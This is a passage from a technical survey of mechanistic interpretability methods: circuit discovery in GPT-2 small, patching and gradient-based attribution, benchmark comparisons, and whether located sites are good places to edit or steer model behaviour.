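The next step was to find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not John. Path patching into their queries pointed to four heads in layers 7 and 8, which attend from the last token to the second "John" and reduce the attention that the name movers give to John. These heads send two signals, one for the repeated name and one for the position where it first occurred, and the position signal has the larger effect. Since they don't attend to the first "John", they must get its position from other heads. Patching into their values led to four more heads at the second "John", two of which depend on heads that record which word came before.

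| Group | Heads | Works at | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went", after the first "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 2 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Induction heads | 2 | Second "John" | Attend to "went", using the record left there |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Last token | Turn the name movers away from John |
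| Name movers | 3 | Last token | Copy the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Last token | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Last token | Copy names when the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they disabled all three name movers at once and saw m fall by just 5 percent. They then repeated the search for direct effects and took the eight strongest heads. Only four of these closely resemble the name movers. The table covers the 23 heads that these experiments identified, out of 26 in the full circuit.

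The circuit kept 87 percent of the model's average m when everything outside it was mean-ablated. But a greedy search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, with a gap of up to 3.09 in m, so the circuit is missing important parts.

The explanation also predicts that the model will make more errors if Mary is repeated too, since it is supposed to find the answer by detecting a repeated name. Wang and colleagues added a sentence like "Mary had a good day", and the average m fell from 3.55 to 1.23. The model scored the wrong name higher in 23.4 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. When the added sentence repeated John instead, this happened in only 0.4 percent of cases, so the extra text alone was not the cause. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

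Later work has kept the main groups of heads but revised parts of the account. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backup heads, but McGrath and colleagues later found such compensation without dropout. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, although the model fails at the task when all MLPs after the first layer are disabled together. Wang and colleagues pooled 15 sentence templates, whereas *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different templates activate distinct circuits, so the 26 heads may be a kind of average that fits no single template exactly. However, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task: IPE* (2025) recovered the same basic circuit with a different method, which scores whole paths from input to output.

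### Deleting connections automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of judgement at each step. Conmy and colleagues automated the process in 2023 with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which prunes the full network:

1. Start with all connections, and go through the parts from the output back to the input.
2. For each connection into a part, replace the value it carries with the one from the corrupted input.
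3. Measure how much further this moves the output from that of the full model, usually by KL divergence.
4. If the increase is below a threshold τ, leave the connection corrupted for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. When no connections are left to test, the circuit consists of those still intact.

This takes up to 32,491 runs per pair of inputs in GPT-2 small, though ACDC can skip the connections into any part whose outgoing connections have all been deleted. Because ACDC tests each deletion with the earlier ones still in place, it can detect some effects that separate tests miss. For example, separate tests would reject both of two interchangeable connections, as in the earlier OR case. ACDC deletes the first one it tests and keeps the second, so the resulting circuit contains only half of the mechanism, and which half depends on the order of testing.

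### Estimating effects from gradients

Attribution patching replaces thousands of patched runs with an estimate. The gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m changes when an activation a changes slightly. If this rate stayed the same all the way from the clean value a to the corrupted value a′, the effect of patching would be

estimated effect = (a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a.

For a vector, one multiplies matching entries and adds the products. One run on the corrupted input gives every a′, one run on the clean input gives every a, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the number of passes stays the same however many units there are. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same method to connections. A connection from part i to part j carries i's output into j's input, so EAP multiplies the change in i's output by the gradient of m with respect to j's input.

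The estimate fails when the rate changes between the original and patched values of a. Suppose m = max(0, a − 1), and patching changes a from 0 to 3.

| Method | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | max(0, 2) − max(0, −1) | 2 |
| Gradient at a = 0 | 3 × 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at a = 3 | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| Average gradient from 0 to 3 | 3 × 2/3 | 2 |

At a = 0 the function is flat, so attribution patching would miss this unit completely. Between 0 and 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so its average is 2/3. Multiplying this average by the change in a, which is 3, gives the correct effect of 2. Integrated gradients averages the gradient in this way.

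In practice, researchers average the gradient over a few points. At the midpoints of five equal steps (0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7), the gradient is 1 at three of them, so the estimate is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. *MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses five steps and compares two versions. EAP-IG-inputs blends the starting vectors of the clean and corrupted sentences, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. EAP-IG-activations blends the activations one layer at a time, which for GPT-2 small takes 60 runs (5 steps × 12 layers) instead of 5.

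The version that takes less compute is exact only if the activation changes at a constant rate as the inputs blend. If a follows 3s² instead of 3s as s goes from 0 to 1, then a is above 1 for only 42 percent of the way, and the estimate is about 1.27 even with infinitely many steps.

Attention also has flat regions: when a head puts 99 percent of its attention on one token, a small change to its query has almost no effect, though a full patch might redirect the attention. AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, therefore recalculates the attention pattern with the patched query or key and uses gradients only for the computation after it. Cancellation can also make the estimates unreliable. If an activation raises m by 2 along one route and lowers it by 1.9 along another, a small error in either gradient can exceed the total effect of 0.1. To reduce this problem, AtP* repeats the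 backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

A different problem arises when even the exact effect of a single change is misleading. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens carrying the same value, 1, and ignores a third carrying 0. Its output is 1. If a researcher removes either of the first two tokens from its view, the attention shifts to the other and the output stays at 1. It changes only if both are removed. The gradient fails for the same reason. For the attention score of token j, before the scores become proportions, it is

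s_j × Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k),

where s is the share of attention each token receives and g is the increase in m per unit of attention to it. The first two tokens have equal g and the third has s = 0, so every term is zero. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and found it on every input they examined.

GIM changes the backward pass to approximate the effect of altering several scores at once. It flattens the attention pattern when computing gradients, which brings in tokens whose values differ. It also holds the rescaling factors constant and corrects for double counting. If X = 3, a query of 4X and a key of 5X give a product of 12 × 15 = 180, so reducing X to 0 lowers the product by 180. The gradient estimate of that drop is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the full effect once through the query and again through the key. GIM divides this estimate by two, which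 gives 180. Averaging the gradient from X = 0 to X = 3 would give the same result.

Whether to estimate single or joint effects depends on the question. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes a change always affects all the interacting scores, which isn't true in every case.

### Learning a mask

A researcher can also treat the choice of a circuit as a training problem. Each connection gets a number g between 0 and 1 and carries the mixture

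g × clean value + (1 − g) × corrupted value.

With the model's own weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts all the g together to minimise

KL(full model, masked model) + λ Σ g.

The first term keeps the output close to the original, and the second pushes connections out of the circuit. After training, a connection stays in the circuit only if its g passes a threshold. Because all the g values are trained together, the mask can account for combinations of connections. It still tends to keep only one of two interchangeable connections, because keeping both increases the second term without reducing the first. Training masks also takes so much memory that Mueller and colleagues could do it only for the smaller models in their benchmark.

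The parts a search finds depend on the training objective. *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023) trained a mask to find the parts of a model that copy a variable's value into a calculation. The objective required that patching these parts from a problem with a different value change the answer accordingly, and that patching them from a problem with a different operation leave the answer unchanged. With both requirements, the mask selected nine attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, and one MLP, and these also worked on new problems. With only the first requirement, it selected a cluster of late MLPs, which presumably carry the finished answer. Patching those MLPs changed the answer when the value differed, but also when the operation did.

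### How the methods compare

One track of *MIB* compares methods for finding circuits. Each method ranks the model's connections or parts, and the benchmark uses the ranking to build circuits containing from 0.1 percent to all of the connections. For each circuit, it replaces the values of everything outside the circuit with those from a corrupted input and measures what share of the model's logit difference remains. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average gap between this share and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower scores are better.

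| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, names | Llama 3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
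| Attribution patching of whole parts | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

"Names" stands for sentences like the one about Mary and John. Information flow routes don't use interventions. They include a connection if the vector one part writes resembles the vector another part reads, and on Llama this did no better than a random ranking. Whole parts score badly partly because the benchmark counts all of a head's outgoing connections toward size when the head is included.

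Exact patching does badly on Qwen, which is surprising because all the gradient methods only approximate it. In a small model trained to contain a known circuit, it scored 0.28 at picking out the true connections, below the 0.5 or so expected from guessing and the 0.81 that EAP-IG-activations got. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because each takes so long. Exact patching also measures the effect of each connection separately, while the benchmark removes many at once, so even exact measurements of single effects may be the wrong quantity for building a circuit.

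All these rankings used values from corrupted inputs. Rankings based on averages did much worse, for instance 0.29 instead of 0.03 for EAP on GPT-2 small. This is partly because the benchmark also tests with corrupted inputs, so the result doesn't show that averages are worse for other purposes.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes other teams' attempts to improve on these results. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores from the three EAP methods and from a learned mask initialized with EAP-IG scores. Nikankin and colleagues recalculated scores on repeated samples of the data and dropped connections that helped in some samples and harmed in others. They also controlled the proportion of helpful connections in the circuit. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths.

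The gains in CMD were small because the best scores were already close to 0. The benchmark's other measure, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the average share of the logit difference that the circuits retain. It can exceed 1, because leaving out parts like the negative name movers makes a circuit favour the right answer more than the full model does. For GPT-2 small on the sentences about names, the combined method raised CPR from 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs to 2.43. Some submissions did clearly worse than the strongest earlier methods in some tests, although Arad and colleagues describe them all as at least comparable. For Qwen on the sentences about names, path scoring had a CMD of 0.57, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG-inputs. For Llama on the multiple-choice questions, Nikankin and colleagues' method had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.14.

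On the benchmark's public test data, GIM later reached an average CPR of 2.13 over 11 combinations of model and task, while EAP-IG-inputs reached 1.56. The two methods had about the same CMD. Edin and colleagues think GIM is better at distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones, which matters less for CMD because CMD was computed from rankings that ignore the sign.

For most searches, EAP-IG-inputs is a sensible way to draw up a shortlist. Patching the 100 highest-ranked connections afterwards takes only 100 runs per pair of inputs and reveals many bad estimates. It won't reveal connections that the ranking wrongly left out, so a random sample of the remaining connections is worth patching too.

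### Errors in choosing sites

Some searches rank heads by where they attend, without intervening. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) examined this approach on prompts that give two people's cities and then ask where one of them lives. In the model Pythia 1B, the five highest-ranked heads attended mainly to the start of the text, where many heads place attention that isn't needed elsewhere. They gave the right city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one. Ma and Rui also ranked heads by attention, but only to decide which ones to patch.

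Averaging over tokens can hide a site. Suppose a head's output at the second "John" raises m by 2 and its output at the last token lowers m by 2. These effects average to zero, although both sites matter. Even without cancellation, an effect of 2 at just one of 14 tokens averages only 0.14. Averaging over sentences with different wording creates a similar problem, because the tenth token may be a name in one and a verb in another. Wang and colleagues therefore treated each combination of a head and a role in the sentence as a separate unit and averaged activations only within a template.

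Choosing sites and measuring their effects on the same data makes the effects look too large. Suppose none of the 144 heads had any effect, and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of the 144 results would be about 0.26 on average, and six or seven heads would lie more than two standard deviations from zero. Almost 1,700 of the 36,864 neurons would too. New data removes this bias because the errors that made a head look important won't recur. *MIB* provides separate data for finding circuits, adjusting methods and testing. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) gives every method the same 100 prompts for the search and tests the results on different prompts.

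### Different circuits from different searches

The circuit a search finds can also depend on the sample of data used. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* ran EAP-IG on several samples of 1,000 sentences from the same set of about 10,000 and confirmed an earlier finding that the circuits differ noticeably between samples. A modified method, CEAP, gave more stable circuits that matched the model's behaviour about as well.

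Changing the method has a larger effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* compared circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For a task about comparing numbers, changing both the replacement value and the way of combining scores across examples lowered the similarity to 0.086, which would mean that two circuits of 100 connections each share about 16.

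Such circuits might still describe the same mechanism, but the evidence is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran ACDC separately for rare and common words on a task in which Pythia models copy a sequence. The circuits had different connections, but the connections specific to one group of words worked 81 to 97 percent as well for other groups. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three of the four circuits recovered at least 99 percent of a full circuit's accuracy.

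*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It varied the search objective, the replacement values, the measure and several other choices, all within the range of published practice. The resulting circuits were more alike than random ones of the same size (instability score 0.27 versus 0.42), but they still differed in both structure and function. The two results are compatible if changing the words leaves the mechanism intact while changing the method selects different parts of the computation. This explanation is still a guess, since *Explanation Multiplicity* covers only one model and one task.

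In either case, a single search isn't enough to identify the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This removes connections included by chance, but not errors that occur in every run. Finding those errors requires comparing the results with those of a different method, which *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes easier by putting 13 search algorithms into one software library.

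### When the measure creates a pattern by depth

A search can produce a consistent result that comes from the measure rather than the model's mechanism. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines a common way of finding which layers matter for a task. A researcher disturbs the early or late layers and compares the loss of accuracy on two kinds of text. If the extra loss on mathematics, compared with the other text, is larger when the early layers are disturbed than when the late ones are, the early layers seem to specialise in mathematics.

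They compared worked solutions to school maths problems with encyclopedia articles. The disturbance moved the output of every layer in the first or last third of the model 20 percent of the way towards its average. Damage D is normal accuracy minus accuracy after the disturbance, and the score is

[D_early(maths) − D_early(articles)] − [D_late(maths) − D_late(articles)].

Li and colleagues scored each model's top prediction against the token three places after the visible text. The score was positive in all five models, which would normally count as good support for early specialisation. They then calculated the score separately for different kinds of token in three of the models.

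| Tokens scored | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Spaces and line breaks | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Content words | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| Numbers | −0.018 | −0.006 | −0.025 |
| All except spaces and line breaks | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |

The positive result comes entirely from whitespace, which makes up 8 to 10 percent of the scored tokens in the maths solutions and less than 3 percent in the articles. These tokenizers often treat the space before a number as a separate token. Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70 to 91 percent of positions in the maths text, regardless of the actual next token. Their accuracy on whitespace there rose from about 2 percent to between 79 and 95 percent. The damage on whitespace was therefore strongly negative, and subtracting it produced a large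 positive score. The early layers' part of the whitespace score was negative, so they did not contribute to the positive result.

Repeating the experiment in more models didn't reveal the problem because the mixture of tokens was much the same each time. When both kinds of text were given the same mixture of tokens as the articles, the score became negative in Qwen and Llama but stayed slightly positive in Gemma, where whitespace outweighed all the other tokens even though its share was small. Breaking the score down by token type is therefore more informative than matching the mixtures.

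Li and colleagues also devised a check that needs only the tokenizer and compares the share of whitespace and the average token length in the two kinds of text. For three new pairs of text collections tested on three models, all nine results matched the check's predictions. This is encouraging but not a strict test, because they had set the boundaries for success after seeing the first experiments' results.

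The setting is unusual because language models learn to predict the next token, not the one three places ahead. With a different mild disturbance and ordinary next-token prediction, the whitespace effect was small. A small effect for content words appeared instead, and it tracked the share of content words that the undisturbed model already predicted correctly. A disturbance can only lower accuracy on tokens the model would otherwise get right, so a comparison between two kinds of text should also report the model's accuracy on each before the intervention.

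## Whether a located site is a good place to change behaviour

Knowing where information passes on a normal run doesn't establish where an edit would change the answer with the fewest side effects. For example, suppose a search has found the heads that carry Mary's name to the end of the sentence. Those heads may not be the best place to intervene to make the model answer "John".

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. When a model is asked where the Space Needle is, its logit for "Seattle" is 4 higher than its logit for "Paris". The MLP in layer 10 contributes 3 logits to this lead, other parts contribute 1, and the MLP in layer 20 contributes none. If a researcher corrupts the input so that the lead vanishes, restoring the layer 10 MLP's original output brings back 3 logits, and restoring the layer 20 MLP's brings back none. Yet rewriting the layer 20 MLP to add 6 logits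 to "Paris" makes the model answer "Paris".

### Causal tracing and the middle layers

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts in GPT-2 XL. They added noise to the starting vectors of a subject such as "Space Needle", restored activations from the run without noise, and measured how much the probability of the right answer, "Seattle", rose. This method made it seem natural to treat where a fact is located and where to change it as the same question.

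Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream while holding the MLPs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, whereas restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. This suggests that information from the lowest layers must pass through the middle MLPs to affect the answer.

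If the middle MLPs retrieve a fact while the model reads the subject's last token, their weights look like the right place to write a new one. ROME, a rank-one update, inserted facts there. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which spreads the update over several layers, and again used causal tracing to choose them, in GPT-J. However, a successful edit at a traced layer doesn't show that tracing found the best layer unless someone also tries the others.

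### Tracing and editing the same facts

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made this comparison for 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They traced each fact and also used ROME to replace it with a false one, at nine different layers. They measured success by

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of the new answer.

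Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 were no easier to overwrite there, although they should be if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

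These figures partly reflect how rarely ROME failed. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Much of the 94.7 percent probably comes from the contrast with the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left tracing much more to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the aim was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is nearly the same task as tracing.

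Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. That conjecture is consistent with ROME's success at so many layers, but it gives no reason to prefer the layer with the largest tracing effect. Tracing was more useful for choosing the token, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens.

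### Trained edits at random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked how well the best possible edit works at a located site, and whether it works better there than elsewhere. They started from inference-time intervention (ITI), a steering method for making models more truthful. ITI trains a probe on every attention head to separate true answers from false ones and selects the heads with the most accurate probes. It then shifts each selected head's output by the difference between the head's average outputs on true and false answers. Wang and Veitch used the probes to select 16 of the 1,024 heads in the chat model Alpaca.

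With the ITI edit, the located heads did far better than 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). The score multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so a model couldn't do well by giving empty answers. This may be weaker evidence than it looks, because ITI uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the directions. A head with a poor probe also gets a poor direction, so the random heads may have done badly only because they received bad edits.

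Wang and Veitch therefore trained an edit for each set of heads, using pairs of true and false answers. In each layer, the edit adds

(a · o) × Σ W_h b_h

to the residual stream. Here o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, W_h is the matrix that carries head h's output into the stream, and the sum covers only the chosen heads. Training adjusts a and b_h to make true answers more likely relative to false ones.

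With trained edits, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the located set, and both came close to the result of training the attention output matrices of the whole model. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them also matched the whole-model result, and none of the five had an accurate probe. If the sample is typical, about 200 of the model's heads would match it.

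An edit to "one head" writes only through that head, but its strength, a · o, depends on all 32 heads in the layer, so the edit is less local than it sounds. This is true of both the random and located sets, so the comparison between them is still fair. It shows that an edit can succeed at a site, even a very small one, that had no special role in the behaviour. The located heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to assign probabilities to given answers. They may have more to do with the knowledge stored in the model than with the text it generates, though Wang and Veitch don't consider this rigorous evidence.

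### Two diffusion models with different results

In some models, tracing predicts where edits work. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by starting with a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps. They also measured how often MEMIT edits succeeded in each group of four neighbouring layers. The rank correlation across layers between the tracing results and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream.

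The low correlation between tracing and editing in Dream was probably not tracing's fault. Two other ways of locating facts, one using gradients and one zeroing MLP outputs, each correlated with tracing at 0.98. The correlation with editing was low because edits kept working in later layers, where the tracing effect had already fallen. Directly comparing layers showed that layers 4 to 7 were the best place to edit in both models, within the early-to-middle range that tracing also identified. So tracing could have found a good region even with a correlation of 0.33, if many other regions are also good.

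Park and Jo's correlation of 0.98 is consistent with Hase and colleagues' result, because Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing can be accurate on average and still be useless for choosing a layer for a particular fact. The token with the largest tracing effect can also differ from the best token to edit. In DiffuGPT-m, a smaller model, tracing effects peaked at the subject's first token, but edits succeeded 91 percent of the time at the last token and 62 percent at the first.

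Park and Jo also show that an edit can fail at a good site. In LLaDA, edits succeeded 92 percent of the time when the new answer was one token long and 27 percent when it was four tokens long. They trained each edit with the whole answer blank, but the model fills in a longer answer step by step. When they also trained on partly filled answers, still editing the same layers, success on four-token answers rose to 73 percent.

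### Forecasting from a small trial

A researcher who can't rely on localisation can try a weak edit before a strong one. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tested how much this helps when steering Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on 3,000 questions. For each question they computed directions in the residual stream from statements with right and wrong answers. They then measured how much adding a direction changed the answer margin (the log-probability of one answer minus that of another) on prompts about the question, prompts about neighbouring facts, and unrelated prompts that test general ability.

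An edit had a target effect if its effect on the target was larger than 95 percent of the effects of random directions. Damage to the other prompts was defined similarly. An edit counted as clean if it had a target effect and did neither kind of damage. Clean edits were uncommon, and in layer 7 the best type of direction produced one for 12.3 percent of questions, compared with 8.9 percent for random directions.

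They then predicted the results at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. One predictor used the model's original margins and a description of the edit. Another also used localisation measures, such as how well the activations separated right from wrong statements. The full predictor added the effects of a trial at a strength of 0.1. The table shows each predictor's AUROC on 500 questions. AUROC is the probability that a predictor ranks a case where the event occurs above one where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

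| Event at the higher strengths | Without localisation | With localisation | With localisation and a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target effect | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Damage to neighbouring facts | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Damage to general ability | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Clean edit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Localisation added almost nothing, and two other models gave similar results. A weak push along a direction unsurprisingly helps to predict the effect of a stronger one, but it also helped to predict side effects. Jing and colleagues used these forecasts on 100 questions to choose how strongly to push, or whether to push at all. When the aim was to suppress an answer, this cut damage to neighbouring facts to 1.8 percent, from 6.0 percent with one fixed strength. They left the model alone in 45 percent of cases.

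All these results concern answer margins. When the model wrote freely, steering didn't reliably turn wrong answers into right ones. The measurements were also little help in predicting where ROME would work, so a trial should use the same kind of edit as the final intervention.

### Sign errors in five models

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied a single-token mistake. When a model calculates a determinant or integrates by parts, it sometimes writes a minus instead of a plus and then does everything else correctly. In one case, Qwen 2.5 72B answered 323 instead of 83 because of one wrong sign.

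To locate the decision, they took the residual stream after each layer and applied the model's final matrix to it, as if that layer were the last. They recorded the layer where the written sign led the other sign by the most. Across five models and two tasks, this layer was in the last quarter of the layers for 70 to 100 percent of the errors. They then computed a direction for "minus" and subtracted it at a few late layers that contributed most to the lead. In new data, this changed between 4 and 93 percent of the wrongly written minus signs, depending on the model and task. The 93 percent is 13 of 14 cases, with a 95 percent interval of about 69 to 99 percent.

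The next table shows results for the determinant task at the highest strength. Most of its figures combine the cases used to choose the layers with the new cases.

| Model | Errors with a late peak | Wrong minus changed | Right minus changed | Right plus changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
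| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 28% | 42% | 0% |

Random directions of the same size changed only 1 of 923 wrong minus signs across both tasks, so general disturbance can't explain the effects. The columns for right answers show that in Llama the direction removed nearly all correct minus signs and left correct plus signs alone, so it acts on the sign rather than the mistake. In Mistral it disrupted both signs.

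Agarwal and colleagues used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, directions and pass marks. They recorded these choices and their predictions before scoring 2,253 new cases, and 23 of the 29 scored predictions passed. One prediction was that Phi-4, the model with the latest peaks, would be the hardest to steer, so they didn't pick out this contrast after seeing the test results.

They attribute Phi-4's resistance to redundancy. About 15 of its late MLPs contribute to the sign, and the median lead on wrong determinants is 17.8 logits, or odds of about 50 million to one. If 15 layers each added 1.2 logits, removing two would lower a lead of 18 only to 15.6. But mean-ablating the 15 layers with the largest contributions lowered Phi-4's lead by just 1.34 logits. If those layers simply added up to the lead, it should have largely disappeared. Other parts may have compensated, or the averages used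 in the ablation may still have pushed towards minus. The measure of contributions may also have missed the parts that matter, in which case the localisation is incomplete. Phi-4 isn't completely resistant, since choosing the strength separately for each case changed about half of the signs.

"The last quarter" is a loose description of a site. It covers 20 layers in Llama, and a choice of token should be easiest to read near the output anyway. Correct signs usually peaked late too, as did the signs in simple subtractions in four of the five models. Since the measure gives nearly the same result everywhere, it can't predict differences in steering.

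The finer tests didn't predict the steering results well either. In Llama, ablating five selected layers together sharply lowered the lead, more than ablating any of 40 random sets of five layers did. In Mistral it had almost no effect, although steering worked there. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that layers which always push towards minus are easier to steer than layers which reinforce whichever sign is already ahead. However, the 93 percent result comes from Llama, whose main layer is the reinforcing kind.

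### Training only the located layers

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) compared a temporary and a permanent edit at the same sites. The models were agents that had to carry out a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now", or ask a question if the request was unclear. Several often asked even when only one item fitted the request. In five model families, a direction at the last token of the prompt separated asking from acting. On new data, changing the activation along this direction made the models act in 72 to 100 percent of the cases where they had asked unnecessarily. Random directions changed at most one case in any family.

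They then tried to make the change permanent by training a small weight update (a LoRA) only in the layers around the located site. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrected answers, using the same training recipe. A successful edit had to reduce unnecessary questions while the model still asked about unclear requests.

In Qwen 2.5 3B, the restricted training met all the criteria on three data samples, and ordinary fine-tuning failed on all three because it damaged the model's ability to ask when it should. The result was reversed in Gemma 2 2B, OLMo 3 7B and Mistral Nemo 12B, and it varied between repetitions in Phi-4. Zavattari and colleagues had written down a geometric rule to predict which method would work better, but both the rule and a revised version failed on a new model family. They then stopped, as they had committed to do.

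Good places for steering were therefore often poor places for training. The best place to steer a behaviour can also differ from the best place to detect it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the layer where steering works best can come well before the layer where a probe is most accurate.

### Whether the localisation was wrong

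One reading of these results is that the localisations are correct, and the only mistake is to infer from them where to control behaviour. Hase and colleagues take this view of causal tracing. Tracing shows where activations carry a fact on a normal run, even if an edit elsewhere can override that fact. Similarly, layer 10 supplied most of the answer in the invented example, although an edit to layer 20 could reverse it. The close agreement between three methods in Dream supports this reading.

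The other reading is that some of the localisations were never well supported. Many researchers have cited a successful edit as evidence that they found the right site. Wang and Veitch point out that such an edit shows only that the behaviour can be changed there. They see no useful sense in which a behaviour is localised at a site if editing there works no better than editing at a random site. For instance, monitoring a small set of heads is enough to track truthfulness only if truthfulness can't change through other heads.

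Which reading fits depends on the original evidence. Causal tracing doesn't rely on weight edits, so the results of Hase and colleagues don't undermine it, though it still has the general problems with noise. For the truthfulness heads, the trained edits remove the support that steering had seemed to give, but they don't show that the heads play no part on normal runs. Testing that would take a different experiment, such as patching the heads between truthful and untruthful answers. Phi-4's sign errors could fit either reading until someone finds what maintains the lead after the ablation.

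### A procedure for choosing where to edit

1. Write down what the edit should change, what it should leave alone and how large a side effect is acceptable. Set some inputs aside for the final test.
2. Use patching, tracing or gradients to draw up a shortlist. Include neighbouring layers and tokens, since the best place to edit may lie beside the place with the largest effect.
3. Try a weak version of the intended edit at each site, and measure the logit difference m, because a weak edit will rarely change the answer. Suppose a strength of 0.1 lowers m by 0.2. If the effect grows in proportion, reversing a lead of 3 takes a strength of just over 1.5, while a lead of 17.8 takes about 8.9, which may push the activations far outside their natural range.
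4. Make the same kind of edit at random sites with the same number of units. If the edit involves training, train it equally hard at each. With 20 random sites, a located site that is no better than the others will still come first about 5 percent of the time.
5. At the chosen site, compare the direction with random directions of the same size and with a direction for an unrelated task.
6. Test the edit on the inputs set aside. Include reworded prompts, similar cases in which the model was already right, and unrelated tasks, and let the model write freely if that is how people will use it.
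7. If the change has to be permanent, repeat the comparison with weight edits, and include ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

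## Scoring an explanation and stating what it supports

When a researcher proposes a circuit or an algorithm, other people need to know how well it fits the model and what conclusions the experiments support, and a single score is rarely enough to establish either.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

For their circuit in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues introduced three tests that researchers still use. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. For any set of parts, let F be the average logit difference m that remains after ablating everything else. Let K be a set of parts removed from both C and M.

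- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so that the circuit alone does about as well as the model.
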